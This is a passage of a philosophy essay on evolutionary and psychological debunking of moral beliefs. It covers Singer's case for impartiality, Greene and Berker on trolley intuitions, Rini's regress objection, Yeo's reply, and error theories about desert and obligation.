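De Lazari-Radek and Singer's main defence is that natural selection would not have led anyone to see a stranger's good as a reason in itself. It would have led people to care about themselves, their relatives, their partners and members of their group for those people's own sake. It might also have led them to help strangers who could become trading partners, and to avoid harming strangers whose group might retaliate.

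The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that the concept of universal love makes no evolutionary sense. Another biologist, Richard Alexander, saw no evidence that human beings are built to help others at a real net cost to themselves. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson reject this individualistic picture and think that competition between groups can favour people who make sacrifices for their own group. But they expect the same competition to favour hostility towards outsiders, so their theory does not predict universal benevolence either.

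If this defence works, Kahane's example no longer fits. The man in the example extends a belief about the grass in his own backyard, but a woman who sees directly that a stranger's death is bad, without reasoning from her feelings about her family, has not extended anything. The dispute then depends partly on the psychological question of whether people's concern for strangers derives from their concern for relatives.

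The weak point is the assumption that selection is so precise. In a small band, nearly everyone within reach was a relative or an ally. A general reluctance to hurt people would have protected relatives well enough, and the occasional stranger too. Cosker-Rowland mentions a version of this objection and does not claim to know whether the claim about strangers is true, but grants it for the sake of argument because the critics had mostly agreed not to contest such empirical claims.

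Singer cannot easily dismiss the objection by saying that selection could not make people care about strangers. The man on the footbridge is also a stranger, and Singer credits selection with making people reluctant to push him. The natural answer is that people are alarmed by the act of pushing, whoever the victim is. But then selection has produced a response that extends well beyond the people it evolved to protect, and sympathy may have come to cover strangers in the same way, which Singer has to deny.

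De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that an intuition has the highest degree of reliability if it meets three conditions: it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree, and there is no plausible explanation of it by evolution or another process that doesn't track the truth. Cofnas objects that when they defend universal benevolence, they consider only evolution and not the other processes covered by the third condition.

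Cofnas also disputes the claim that Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist thinkers independently arrived at something similar in the Golden Rule. The rule does not mention animals, and its common negative form, which forbids doing to others what one would hate, doesn't require anyone to maximise anything. The Jewish sage Hillel told a convert that the rest of the Torah was commentary on the rule, but rabbinic writers also declared many other things, including the sabbath and charity, equal to all the commandments. Mencius, a leading Confucian, called a philosopher who taught impartial care a beast. Cofnas thinks it more likely that moral teachers in many places noticed that people behave better when they imagine themselves in someone else's position.

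He explains belief in universal benevolence by a combination of processes, including empathy, self-interest and the habit of making one's judgments consistent. He admits that this is only a "how-possibly" explanation, meaning that known mechanisms could have produced the belief under plausible conditions, but nobody can confirm that those conditions held. He argues that evolutionary explanations of partiality are no better, so either how-possibly explanations discredit universal benevolence too, or they don't discredit beliefs at all and de Lazari-Radek and Singer have no case against partiality.

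Cofnas thinks that even a possible explanation discredits a belief, because it is simpler not to posit objective moral facts when known causes could explain why people believe in them. This reason applies equally to every belief about such facts, so it can't support debunking only some of them. It does not affect people who think that moral facts are ordinary natural facts. Someone who agrees with Cosker-Rowland that a possible explanation isn't yet a good reason for doubt must apply the same standard to the moral beliefs she wants to debunk, and produce better evidence for their origins than a plausible story about prehistory.

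### Cosker-Rowland's two constructions

Cosker-Rowland rejects the claim that every partial debunking argument must spread doubt to the remaining moral beliefs, and offers two that are meant not to. In both, Cosker-Rowland grants that evolution discredits deontological judgments, or judgments that favour oneself and one's family, and then asks what someone could still believe.

The first construction is for internalists, who hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire or aim of hers, and that she has reason to pursue most of what she wants. On this view, if she doesn't enjoy classical music and going to a concert would serve none of her other aims, she has no reason to go. Bernard Williams defended internalism by arguing that when we claim someone has a reason, we must be saying something distinctive about *her*, and not merely that it would be good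 if she acted. Kate Manne thinks that offering someone a reason is part of reasoning with her, as opposed to managing her, and is out of place if nothing she cares about is at stake. Other internalists argue that a reason must be something that could motivate the person. Still others point out that people's reasons for belief depend on what they already believe, and infer that reasons for action depend on what people already want.

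It is hard to see how any of these abstract views would have helped anybody's children survive. One objection is that internalists may be better at persuading people, because they appeal to what their listeners want. Cosker-Rowland replies that nobody has shown this, and that anyone can appeal to a listener's motives, whatever their own theory of reasons. Selection also would not have favoured the belief that people have reason to satisfy all their desires. A desire already disposes a person to act, so the belief would add little. Many desires are also bad for reproduction, such as Gauguin's desire to paint, which leads him to neglect his family in Williams's example.

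An internalist can therefore keep her own view while attacking the belief that parents have special reasons to help their children regardless of what the parents want. Most parents want to help their children, and on her view they have reason to act on that desire even though evolution presumably explains it. She rejects only the claim that a parent without the desire would have the same reason.

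Externalists think that some reasons hold whatever a person wants, so they need a different construction, which relies on the claim about strangers. It starts from two judgments that many people find self-evident: there is strong reason not to kill or assault innocent strangers, and strong reason to save their lives when this is easy. It then adds the judgment that if people have such reasons regarding some individuals, they have them regarding all. Together these judgments imply that people have reasons to protect everyone. This argument moves from strangers to one's own family, whereas the man with the grass reasons from his own backyard to the rest of the world.

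The externalist also has an answer to Kahane's point about pain. Manne calls agony, hunger, thirst and freezing "bodily imperatives", states that torturers exploit and that she regards as a kind of desire. Cosker-Rowland finds it directly intuitive, without first thinking about one's own agony, that there is reason to relieve a stranger in such a state. If so, the belief that a stranger's agony matters could survive even if selection explains why people think their own pain is bad. This step is the least convincing, because people know what agony is like from their own pain, and it would be surprising if their dislike of it played no part in their judgments about others.

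| | For internalists | For externalists |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs kept | People have reason to do what serves their desires | Everyone has reason not to kill or assault others, to save lives and to relieve agony |
| Main assumption | Selection did not produce the abstract judgments that support internalism | Selection did not produce direct concern for strangers |
| Beliefs given up | There are deontological or partial reasons that go beyond people's desires | People have special reasons, not derived from other reasons, to favour themselves and their families |
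| What is left of ordinary morality | Most of it for most people, who care about others and want to avoid blame; a killer with no such desires may have no reason to stop | Protection of life and relief of suffering, but no basic duty to put one's own children first |

Neither construction leads directly to utilitarianism. An internalist might reach it by defining a good thing as something there are reasons to favour. It would then be good for everyone to get what they want. She could add Sidgwick's claim that each person's good is equally important. Cosker-Rowland admits that this is somewhat paradoxical. An internalist would also have to explain why somebody who wants nothing for other people should aim at their good.

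Cosker-Rowland concludes that partial debunking works better against kinds of reasons than against whole theories. One good target is the belief that people have reason to keep a promise, or to punish a wrongdoer, just because of what happened in the past. Groups whose members felt bound by their agreements could divide tasks and share goods, which would have helped them survive whether or not promises really bind anyone. Debunking this belief would be a serious problem for theories such as W. D. Ross's, which includes a basic duty to keep promises, but it would not refute deontology in general.

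### Whether reflection frees a belief from its origin

Some philosophers concede that people's values began with natural selection but think that reflection has since made them independent of it. William FitzPatrick gives the example of the Taliban's treatment of girls. People who condemn it can explain that it is cruel, demeaning and unjust, and FitzPatrick thinks they hold their belief because they have grasped these reasons. He argues that, with the right training, people can reason about ethics without distortion from evolution, as they do about mathematics.

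McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, replies that nobody can start thinking about whether an act is wrong without some prior notion of what makes acts wrong, and that this notion comes from evolved dispositions. He compares moral reflection to a scientist working with inaccurate data from incompetent assistants. Thinking carefully about the data will not make them accurate. The scientist might correct them with knowledge from another source, but McKay thinks we have no other source in ethics.

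Russ Shafer-Landau has suggested that people could begin again from beliefs with no clear reproductive advantage, such as the belief that everyone has equal moral value. Singer defends impartiality in much the same way. McKay answers that ideas undergo selection too. A ban on contraception can spread because the people who accept it have more children, and belief in equal access to education may spread because it brings economic advantages. Neither explanation involves moral truth. He adds that a belief can be open to doubt even if no kind of selection shaped it. Selection made human faculties such as perception reliable, so a moral capacity that owed nothing to selection would probably be unreliable.

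This last argument holds the partial debunker to a demanding standard. If she doesn't know where a belief came from, she has no good reason to trace it to a bad source, and under the milder rules she may keep it. McKay denies that people must explain why their faculties are reliable before they can trust them, but here he comes close to requiring it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could also reply that selection did favour a general capacity to reason. McKay doesn't dispute that capacity and doubts only the moral beliefs it is applied to.

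We may well learn through reason that if anyone's good matters, everyone's matters equally, just as we learn that the grass in one backyard isn't special. Selection doesn't obviously explain that conditional belief. But the conditional doesn't establish that death or pain is bad. The judgment that five deaths are worse than one depends on the idea that death is bad and the idea that each person counts equally, and only the second has a good claim to come from reason.

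Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, is more hopeful about reflection. People make folk judgments without instruction in a subject, and they reach theoretical judgments by making the assumptions behind folk judgments explicit and examining them. In biology, somebody might assume that all birds fly, notice that penguins are birds, and revise the assumption. Scarfone thinks moral philosophy can correct folk morality in a similar way. On this view, evolutionary debunking shows that a theoretical moral judgment is unjustified if someone infers it *merely* from folk judgments.

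Scarfone objects to the idea that bad starting points always ruin the result, because evolution also produced the capacities people use in physics and even the ones they use to assess debunking arguments. McKay has a reasonable answer for physics, which starts from basic beliefs about people's surroundings that selection favoured for being accurate.

Scarfone illustrates how a correction might work with a driver whose speedometer is faulty but who can still work out the car's speed from the engine's revolutions and the size of the tyres. In ethics, some non-moral faculty would have to play the same role, but Scarfone does not say which one or claim that such a correction has already happened. So Scarfone and McKay disagree less than they seem to. Reflection can repair moral beliefs if it has an independent source to draw on, but neither identifies one.

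A utilitarian who thinks that everyone's well-being matters equally still has to ask how she reached that belief, even though it is theoretical. If she only made her ordinary sympathies more consistent, the doubt about them applies to her belief too. If she relied on the idea that there is no relevant difference between people, that idea may withstand the doubt, but she still needs a reason to think that anyone's well-being matters.

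### Empathy and the spread of liberal values

Michael Huemer argues from history that people discover moral truths. Societies with very different traditions have moved towards liberal values, and he thinks the best explanation is that people have come to recognise that liberalism is objectively correct. If he is right, impartial concern has a source that tracks the truth, whatever its evolutionary origins.

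Cofnas explains the trend by two other processes. One is that many people favour liberal values out of self-interest. The other is that as societies become richer and more advanced, they suppress violence more effectively and make it easier for people to empathise with others. Empathy has a strong evolutionary explanation. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that it motivates animals to help others in distress, and that it works as one would expect if it evolved through benefits to relatives and to partners who return favours. Cofnas therefore regards moral beliefs that come from empathy as open to debunking.

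Self-interest can explain why a slave thinks slavery is wrong, but it explains less well why a slave-owner's daughter comes to agree. To explain her belief, Cofnas would probably have to appeal to empathy, and it is hard to settle whether empathy is a reliable guide to moral truth without taking a moral position. Empathy often gives people accurate information about what others are feeling. If suffering matters, a process that makes people notice more of it will often improve their moral beliefs, but if it doesn't, empathy merely gives them stronger feelings about something unimportant. The history of liberalism does not settle whether suffering matters, and Cofnas himself concludes that the convergence on liberalism supports neither moral realism nor its opponents.

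The most troubling part of this account for a partial debunker is that the same evolved empathy might explain concern for the five people on the track. She can say that empathy responds to something morally important, but her opponent can say the same about alarm at violence.

### Which partial arguments pass

How far doubt spreads depends on what the debunker thinks is wrong with the source. If her only complaint is that natural selection does not track moral truth, the complaint applies to every moral belief that selection explains well. Singer's evolutionary argument against the objection to pushing a man off a footbridge to save others therefore also casts doubt on beliefs he keeps, because selection explains the belief that pain is bad and the wish to save lives at least as well as it explains our alarm at pushing. Greene's argument against retribution has the same problem if the person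 making it still relies on the belief that suffering is bad. An internalist could use either argument without undermining her own view, which does not depend on these beliefs.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument against partiality passes this check if natural selection did not produce direct concern for strangers. The evidence that it didn't is mostly theoretical, and there is a serious possibility that selection produced a broad, imprecise sympathy that extends to them. Even if they are right about strangers, their argument favours impartial views in general and not utilitarianism in particular, because it doesn't show which theory of well-being to accept.

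Debunking arguments with a more specific complaint are less likely to undermine the beliefs the debunker keeps. Suppose a debunker objects to the influence of personal force because it makes no moral difference whether muscles or gravity kill a man. That objection does not apply to the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, even if natural selection produced both responses, because the number of deaths has nothing to do with muscles. Jaquet's argument against speciesism and the argument about applicants' names avoid the problem for a similar reason. None of these arguments needs a theory about prehistory, but each relies on a judgment that some influence, such as muscular force or an applicant's race, is morally irrelevant, and the debunker must be able to defend that judgment.

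## Checking the moral judgments that the argument itself relies on

A debunker usually argues that the source of a moral belief doesn't track the truth because it responds to something that makes no moral difference. The claim that this thing makes no moral difference is itself a moral judgment, and experiments can't supply it. For example, *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker 2009) quotes Singer's remark that it can't matter whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

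Most people would agree with Singer that the age of a way of killing makes no moral difference, but his argument needs a different judgment. People who object to pushing the stranger off the footbridge object to the push itself, not to its being an ancient way to kill. Its age matters only to Singer's explanation of why pushing alarms them. To conclude that the alarm misleads them, he has to judge that killing someone with a push is no worse than killing him with a switch, which is much closer to what his opponents deny.

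### Berker's objection and Greene's reply

Berker looks for an argument that could get a debunker from Greene's brain scans to the conclusion that deontological intuitions deserve less trust than consequentialist ones, and he quickly rejects three candidates. The first is that emotion is a worse guide than reasoning, but a long tradition in ethics treats emotions as a way of discerning what matters. The second is that emotional responses are mental shortcuts of a kind known to go wrong outside ethics. Psychologists can identify bad shortcuts in reasoning about probability because they know the right answers, but deontologists and consequentialists disagree about the right answers in ethics. The third is that deontological intuitions are products of evolution, but consequentialist intuitions presumably are too.

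The argument Berker takes seriously has two premises. The first is that the emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to the features that make a dilemma "personal", and the second is that these features are morally irrelevant. Berker approves of the second premise being openly moral, because the argument then doesn't try to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. But he thinks it also makes the neuroscience unnecessary. If a debunker can tell by reflection alone that personal harm is no worse than impersonal harm, she already has a reason to discount the intuition, whichever part of the brain it comes from. He adds that nobody has correctly described the features that trigger deontological judgments, and that once somebody does, those features may no longer look irrelevant.

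In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), a reply he circulated as work in progress, Greene agrees that his argument needs a moral premise but denies that this makes the science unnecessary. For example, research indicates that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. To conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, we also have to assume that juries ought to treat race as irrelevant, which the research doesn't show. But no one could have learned from that assumption alone that juries were violating it.

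The jury example applies a value that nearly everyone already holds, so Greene adds an example that challenges people's values. He describes half-siblings who met as adults and fell in love, and supposes that both have been sterilised. If people feel repelled by incest because it gave their ancestors' children genetic diseases, and this couple will have no children, it is unclear why the repulsion should carry any moral weight. The argument assumes that an act's effects in ancestral conditions don't bear on whether it is wrong today, unless it still does similar harm. Greene concludes that if such a relationship is harmless and nobody can justify condemning it except by intuition, people have no reason to think it wrong.

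He then applies the same pattern to the footbridge case. When he sorted the answers from his experiment into yes and no, 31% approved of pushing the man by hand and 33% of pushing him with a pole. 59% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor when the switch was nearby, and 63% when it was far away. He adds the premise that personal force is morally irrelevant and concludes that people's judgments about trolley cases are at least somewhat unreliable. He thinks deontologists can hardly reject that premise, so he isn't begging the question against them.

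Greene is right that an argument can need a moral premise without resting on that premise alone. Before the experiment, someone could have believed that muscular force is morally irrelevant without suspecting that it influenced her judgments. Greene concedes most of Berker's point about the brain scans, since he says they matter only as support for a psychological theory that other evidence also supports.

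However, the shared premise covers less than the debunker needs. When a nearby switch opened the trapdoor, 41% still rejected the act, compared with 67% for the pole. Unless some people approve of the pole and reject the trapdoor, about three in five of those who condemn the pole would also condemn the trapdoor. Force doesn't explain their objection to the trapdoor. They may be responding to the use of a man's body to stop the trolley, and few deontologists would agree that *this* is irrelevant. Peter Königs, quoted in the lecture slides *quick objections*, also points out that a deontologist may already trust general principles more than reactions to particular cases. Her view would then be little affected if some of those reactions turned out to depend on irrelevant factors.

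### Rini's regress

In 2016 Regina Rini argued that the debunker's moral premise leads to an infinite regress. In the footbridge case it would go like this:

1. The debunker says that alarm at close-range violence produces the objection to pushing, and that this alarm doesn't track the moral truth.
2. To defend the claim about tracking, she relies on other moral judgments, such as the judgment that a push is no worse than a switch.
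3. Those judgments also have psychological causes. She has just argued that some moral judgments are unreliable, so she has reason to worry about others that resemble them.
4. To be responsible, she must show that the process behind the judgments she relied on does track the moral truth.
5. She can show this only by relying on further moral judgments. These have causes of their own, so the worry in step 3 arises again.

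Rini compares the debunker to someone testing whether a cat can recognise spiders. The tester watches whether the cat pounces on spiders and ignores balls of dust, and to do this she has to know which things are spiders. Likewise, Rini thinks, nobody can find out whether a process detects wrongness without judging which acts are wrong.

People who defend a moral view usually stop justifying it at some point without investigating their own psychology. Rini thinks debunkers can't stop there, because they have treated the causes of moral judgments as grounds for doubting them. The better a debunker's argument works, the more reason people have to ask what causes similar judgments, including the debunker's own. Rini adds that the more judgments debunkers attack, the more likely it is that the judgments they rely on resemble those they attack.

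On this view, partial debunking is in a weaker position than global debunking, which Rini thinks can escape the regress. In *Moral Disturbances*, an interview by Richard Marshall, she notes that Sidgwick thought the reverse. He held that psychological arguments for general moral scepticism face such a regress, but that psychology might still discredit particular judgments and so settle a disagreement.

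### Cosker-Rowland's reply

Cosker-Rowland holds that, under *Good Reason to Believe Unreliable*, the debunker may rely on her judgment of irrelevance as long as nobody has good reason to think it came from a process that doesn't track the truth. She doesn't have to show that the process does track the truth. This avoids a regress, because she can lack a reason to doubt her judgment without making another moral judgment to show that its source is reliable.

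Rini appeals to the fact that people who learn that some of their perceptions are unreliable should wonder about the others. Cosker-Rowland agrees, but thinks they need not keep wondering forever. If they check and find no sign that the same fault affects their other perceptions, their original discovery no longer gives them a reason to worry, even though they haven't proved those perceptions reliable.

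This answer to the regress seems right, because Rini's stricter demand resembles the demand for an independent reason to trust one's senses, which nobody can meet. But the debunker still has to check her moral judgments, and the reply doesn't make her premise persuasive. Singer, for example, judges that killing someone with a push is no worse than killing someone with a switch. If nobody has good reason to trace this judgment to a bad source, he may rely on it in his own thinking, but a deontologist who rejects it can still complain that he has assumed what he set out to prove.

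### The Loop experiment

Thomson used her loop case, in which the one person's body has to stop the trolley, to argue against the doctrine of double effect. In *Putting the Trolley in Order*, Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) tested whether intuitions about the case are stable enough to support her argument.

Liao and colleagues asked people whether it was permissible to press a button that would send the trolley onto the looping track. Some people read this case first, some read it after the standard case, in which the side track doesn't loop back, and some read it after a case called Push, in which someone saves the five by putting a bystander in the trolley's path. A larger proportion approved of pressing the button after reading the standard case than after reading Push. They conclude that this order effect undermines the use of intuitions about the loop as evidence.

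Philosophers can't assume that they are immune to order effects. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2015) reports that, in the pair's earlier work, the order in which such dilemmas were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's.

Yeo (2020), in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, reconstructs the debunking argument in two premises:

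- *Causal premise:* The process that causes intuitions about the loop is subject to order effects, and these are not due to learning.
- *Theoretical premise:* If a process is subject to order effects that are not due to learning, it does not track the moral truth.

The exception for learning is needed because people can have a good reason to answer differently the second time. A reader who has just considered Push may notice that the loop case also involves using someone's body to stop the trolley, and become less willing to approve. She would be responding to something that many philosophers think matters. Demaree-Cotton, in *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, argues more generally that a belief may depend on an irrelevant factor without coming from a defective process, because we can infer very little about the process from the dependence. To concentrate on the regress, Yeo assumes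 that learning isn't the explanation here, but admits that nobody has conclusively ruled it out.

### Yeo's reply

Rini thinks that Liao and colleagues can support their theoretical premise only by generalising from moral judgments about particular acts, such as our refusal to say that breaking a promise is wrong if we read about it first but permissible if we read about it second. Yeo thinks they could also rely on the conceptual intuition that the order in which people hear about two acts can't change whether either is morally permissible. If a judgment changes with order, we immediately reject it rather than suspect that the moral truth changes too, whereas a counterexample to the claim that only pleasure is valuable makes us less confident in the claim.

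Yeo also changes the test of the cat. Suppose one of two boxes holds a spider and the other holds a ball of dust, and the tester doesn't know which is which. The cat pounces on each box about half the time. If it pounces whenever it takes something for a spider, the tester can tell that it is bad at recognising spiders. She only has to assume that the contents of the boxes don't change places.

This works well for order effects and other arguments from inconsistency, but it helps Singer and Greene less. Someone who thinks a violent push is worse than using a switch may be mistaken, but she hasn't misunderstood what morality is. The claim that muscular force makes no difference is a moral judgment about killing, however obvious it seems, so a debunker who relies on it needs another way to stop the regress.

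A debunker might check the moral judgments she relies on by comparing them with those she attacks. Debunking one moral judgment gives reason to doubt another only if the two are alike in a way that affects their reliability. Yeo thinks judgments about promises differ enough from judgments about the loop case to avoid this doubt, since promises depend on what someone has said and needn't involve bodily harm. Because it is hard to know which similarities matter, Yeo prefers to test directly for the flaw. *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel 2012) found no order effect on judgments about the Push case. Liao and colleagues could therefore rely on those judgments without worrying that they have the same flaw as judgments about the loop case.

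Rini might answer that judgments about Push could be unreliable for some other reason. Yeo replies that a debunker doesn't have to show that her premises are free of every possible flaw, and that a critic who demands this is a general sceptic. Yeo's reply is fair, but stability is weak evidence of reliability, since Kahane's doting mother would give the same answer about her son regardless of the order of the questions.

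The judgments Singer needs are also the less stable ones. Wiegmann and colleagues argue that order affects judgments only when people consider an act they normally accept immediately after one they reject. Condemnation of Push is therefore stable, while approval of turning the trolley falls after people have considered Push. If resistance to order effects were the only test, the deontological judgment would do better than the consequentialist one.

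Yeo's next argument is that even a real regress might only weaken the debunking. Suppose the theoretical premise gains 0.1 in justification. Let *D* be the fraction of this gain that intuitions about the loop lose, *S* the fraction of their loss that the supporting judgments suffer because they are similar, and *B* the fraction of that second loss that comes back to the premise. Each lies between 0 and 1. The premise keeps 0.1 − (0.1 × *D* × *S* × *B*), which is zero only if all three equal 1. With *D* at 0.5, *S* at 0.7 and *B* at 1, it keeps 0.065. (Yeo follows the effect round once. As the premise weakens, the intuitions about the loop recover slightly, and so do the supporting judgments. Allowing for this, the premise ends up with 0.1 ÷ (1 + *D* × *S* × *B*), or about 0.074.)

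The calculation is a good answer to the idea that debunking must cancel itself out, but it doesn't address Rini's main objection. It starts from the assumption that the premise had some justification, and Rini thinks the debunker never acquires suitable grounds for it.

Yeo's last argument does address that complaint. A debunking argument can show a person that two of her beliefs conflict, even if no opponent puts it forward and vouches for its premises. Here the conflict is between her trust in her intuition about the loop and her conviction that order can't matter. She has to give one of them up, and most people will be far surer about order. We can't prove that this conviction is correct, just as an optometrist can't prove that her own eyes are reliable before testing a patient's. But if the optometrist was drunk when she diagnosed colour-blindness, the patient has a good reason to ignore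 her. Yeo tentatively proposes that debunking works when people have enough justification for trusting the judgments it relies on, and more than they have for trusting the judgment it targets.

Rini accepts something similar for individuals. She tells Marshall that a person who wants to keep emotion out of her moral thinking can learn from neuroscience that reasoning she thought was calm was in fact emotional. Someone who never shared that ideal can ignore the finding. If this is right, the regress mainly threatens debunkers whose audience disputes their moral premises. Greene's premise about muscular force is fairly safe, but Singer's judgment that pushing someone is no worse than flipping a switch is not.

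### Testing judgments about what matters

A debunker's judgments about what is morally relevant could also be unstable. In *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, Andow (2019) tested this in a series of experiments with trolley cases. In one, 300 people said whether the fact that an act would save five lives was at least one moral reason for it. For the switch case, 93% agreed when it came first and 75% when it came after a case in which someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge. For the loop case, 93% agreed after the switch case and 84% after the bridge case.

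Order had smaller and less consistent effects in Andow's other experiments, and he concludes that critics now need better evidence that such intuitions are unstable. But in an experiment with 204 people, about one in five gave inconsistent answers, for instance by saying that saving five lives counted in favour of the switch but not of the push. Andow asked about the relevance of deaths, not of muscular force. His results give a debunker some reason to test her premises, even one as basic as the idea that saving lives counts in an act's favour.

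### A procedure for checking the premises

A debunker can check her own argument in four steps.

1. She lists every moral judgment she uses to call the source off track. Each judgment of irrelevance should concern the feature people respond to, such as the push, rather than a fact about how the response evolved.
2. She asks whether any of these judgments belongs to the target, simply denies it, or follows only from the theory she hopes to support.
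3. She asks whether there is good reason to trace any of them to the source she is attacking, or to think that they have the same flaw. Where she can, she tests this, for example by changing the order of the cases.
4. She asks whether she, and the people she wants to persuade, are surer of these judgments than of the target.

| Argument | Moral premise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singer on the footbridge | Killing with a push is no worse than killing with a switch | Fails the second step for anyone who objects to pushing, because it denies the target |
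| Greene on personal force | It makes no difference whether muscles or gravity supply the force | Passes, but discredits only the extra condemnation that force produces |
| Greene on incest | Harm in ancestral conditions doesn't make an act wrong today | Passes, though another justification for the taboo might survive |
| Liao and colleagues on the loop | The order of cases can't change what is permissible | Passes, if learning doesn't explain the effect |

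A debunking argument that relies on a moral judgment can fail in three ways. It is circular if, for example, a utilitarian says it is irrelevant that the man is pushed in the footbridge case because only the number of deaths matters. It undermines itself if its premise has the same flaw as the judgments it targets. For example, someone might reject intuitions about the loop case because they change with the order in which cases are presented, but rely on people's approval of pulling the switch, which also changes with order. It is too weak if its premise is less certain than the judgment it targets, because people who learn of the conflict then have more reason to doubt the premise.

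Sometimes a debunker can solve the problem by narrowing her premise. Instead of claiming that pushing is no worse than using a switch, she can claim only that muscular force makes no moral difference. The narrower premise will usually discredit less. If she can't find one that passes the check, she can explain why people hold the targeted belief but can't give them a reason to abandon it.

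## Checking whether an error theory of some moral claims reaches the rest

A partial error theorist objects to what certain moral claims presuppose, whatever caused people to believe them. To find out whether her doubt will spread to her other moral beliefs, she has to check whether they presuppose the same thing.

Dines (2023), in *Ethics Without Errors*, draws a two-step method for establishing an error theory from Joyce's work. The conceptual step identifies something essential to claims of a certain kind, and the substantive step shows that nothing in the world fits it. Joyce's example is *tapu*, a kind of forbiddenness recognised in some Polynesian cultures. Something tapu carries a pollution that passes to people by contact, spreads from them like an infection, and disappears after ritual washing. No such pollution exists, so nothing is tapu.

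### Desert and free will

An error theory about desert follows the same recipe:

- *Conceptual step:* The claim that a wrongdoer deserves blame or punishment presupposes that her action did not ultimately result from factors beyond her control.
- *Substantive step:* Everything people do ultimately results from factors beyond their control.
- *Conclusion:* No claim that a wrongdoer deserves blame or punishment is true.

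The target is what Derk Pereboom, a leading sceptic about free will, calls basic desert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), a person deserves blame in this sense just because she knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming her does any good. Some sceptics isolate the idea by imagining an all-knowing judge who punishes people after death, when punishment can no longer deter or reform anybody. If a murderer should still get worse treatment than a shoplifter, only basic desert could justify the difference.

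Pereboom supports the conceptual step with a story about a man called Plum. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and as a result he inevitably decides to kill a woman called White. No irresistible desire drives him, and he can often regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. Many people judge that he doesn't deserve blame. Pereboom then replaces the neuroscientists with ordinary natural causes and asks why that should matter, since Plum had no more control over those. For the substantive step, he argues that Plum would have no more control over his decision if it were partly random.

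Compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if earlier events determine everything people do, reject the conceptual step. Some say Plum does deserve blame, and others look for a relevant difference between neuroscientists and natural causes. Libertarians reject the substantive step because they think people do have the stronger kind of control. If both steps are sound, which other moral claims are also untrue?

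Doubt about moral responsibility doesn't seem to threaten the badness of pain. A toothache is bad for the person who has it, though nobody chose it. Whether such doubt threatens the badness of actions is more controversial. Peter van Inwagen tells of a philosopher who denied moral responsibility but, when somebody stole his books, called it "a shoddy thing to do". Van Inwagen thinks nobody can consistently say both. Sceptics about responsibility reply that if a brain disease made a serial killer blameless, his killings would still be bad. That seems right, because calling an act bad in this sense requires only a standard that separates good acts from bad ones.

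Whether blame survives depends on what blaming someone involves. According to Pereboom, resentment and guilt presuppose basic desert. But one can also blame a man by asking him to explain himself, telling him he acted badly and urging him to change. The purpose is to protect people, repair relationships and improve his character, and none of this requires him to deserve suffering.

Sceptics about desert rely on fairness when they say it is unfair to hold people responsible for things that are ultimately beyond their control. If fairness just meant giving people what they deserve, they would be using the notion they reject. They also can't object to jailing an innocent man on the ground that he doesn't deserve it, since on their view a murderer doesn't deserve it either. They need an account of fairness that doesn't mention desert, perhaps one on which nobody should suffer harm that they could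 reasonably refuse to accept.

### Whether obligation goes too

Obligation is the most serious case. Pereboom (2024), in *Obligation and Responsibility*, reviews an argument by Ishtiyaque Haji that runs roughly as follows:

1. If a person ought to do something, she can do it.
2. If it is wrong for her to do something, she ought to refrain from it.
3. So if it is wrong for her to do something, she can refrain from it.
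4. If determinism is true, nobody can do anything other than what they actually do.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody ever does anything wrong.

Haji has also argued that people's reasons for action depend on the ability to do otherwise, and that the other central moral notions fail without such reasons. In *Reason's Debt to Freedom*, Pereboom calls this argument an especially strong threat to views like his own.

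Nelkin adds in *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism* that the trouble may not depend on determinism. If randomness gives people no extra control of the kind desert requires, it presumably gives them none of the kind obligation requires. Doubt then spreads from obligations to rights. Pereboom wants to replace punishment with detention, on the model of quarantine, and he justifies this by people's right to defend themselves. But a right seems to involve duties for others. The last person on earth might still have a right to life, because anyone who turned up would have a duty to respect it. If the idea of a duty is incoherent, however, the idea of a right probably is too.

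In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom concedes that determinism would threaten obligation, but he keeps another sense of "ought". When we say that Larry ought to win the lottery after all his bad luck, we mean that it would be a good thing, and we aren't demanding anything of him. Pereboom thinks we can likewise tell an abusive husband that he ought not to behave that way in future. Saying this recommends better behavior and may help to bring it about. The position is coherent, but it extends an error theory that began with desert to the claim that the husband had an obligation to stop.

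One way to keep obligation is to deny that "ought" implies "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several experiments in which ordinary people thought that someone could have a moral obligation she could not meet, although their judgments about blame depended heavily on what she could do. The other way is to say that obligation requires only an everyday kind of ability. Pereboom imagines Mario, who speaks Italian and English and orders in English from an Italian waiter. "You could have ordered in Italian" seems true, even if the state of the world before Mario was born determined what he would say. If obligation requires no more than this, the error theory about desert need not extend to obligation.

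### When a false assumption makes a claim untrue

People often make false assumptions about things without saying anything false about them. For centuries almost everyone assumed that water was an element, but they were still right that it puts out fires. By contrast, when people called a woman a witch, what they said was false, because no one has supernatural powers. Joyce explains the difference by saying that the whole point of calling a woman a witch was to attribute such powers to her, whereas people could go on talking about water for much the same purposes after they learned that it was a compound. He also argues that we wouldn't translate a foreign word as "witch" if its speakers applied it to women without supposing that they had magical powers.

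Joyce uses this test to defend an error theory of all moral claims, as J. L. Mackie had done in 1977. Both think moral claims presuppose that moral demands have a special authority, which gives everyone a real reason to comply, whatever they want. The rules of etiquette lack this authority. They also apply to people who don't care about them, but someone who ignores them need not be irrational. Mackie and Joyce think that nothing has such authority, and therefore that no act is morally wrong.

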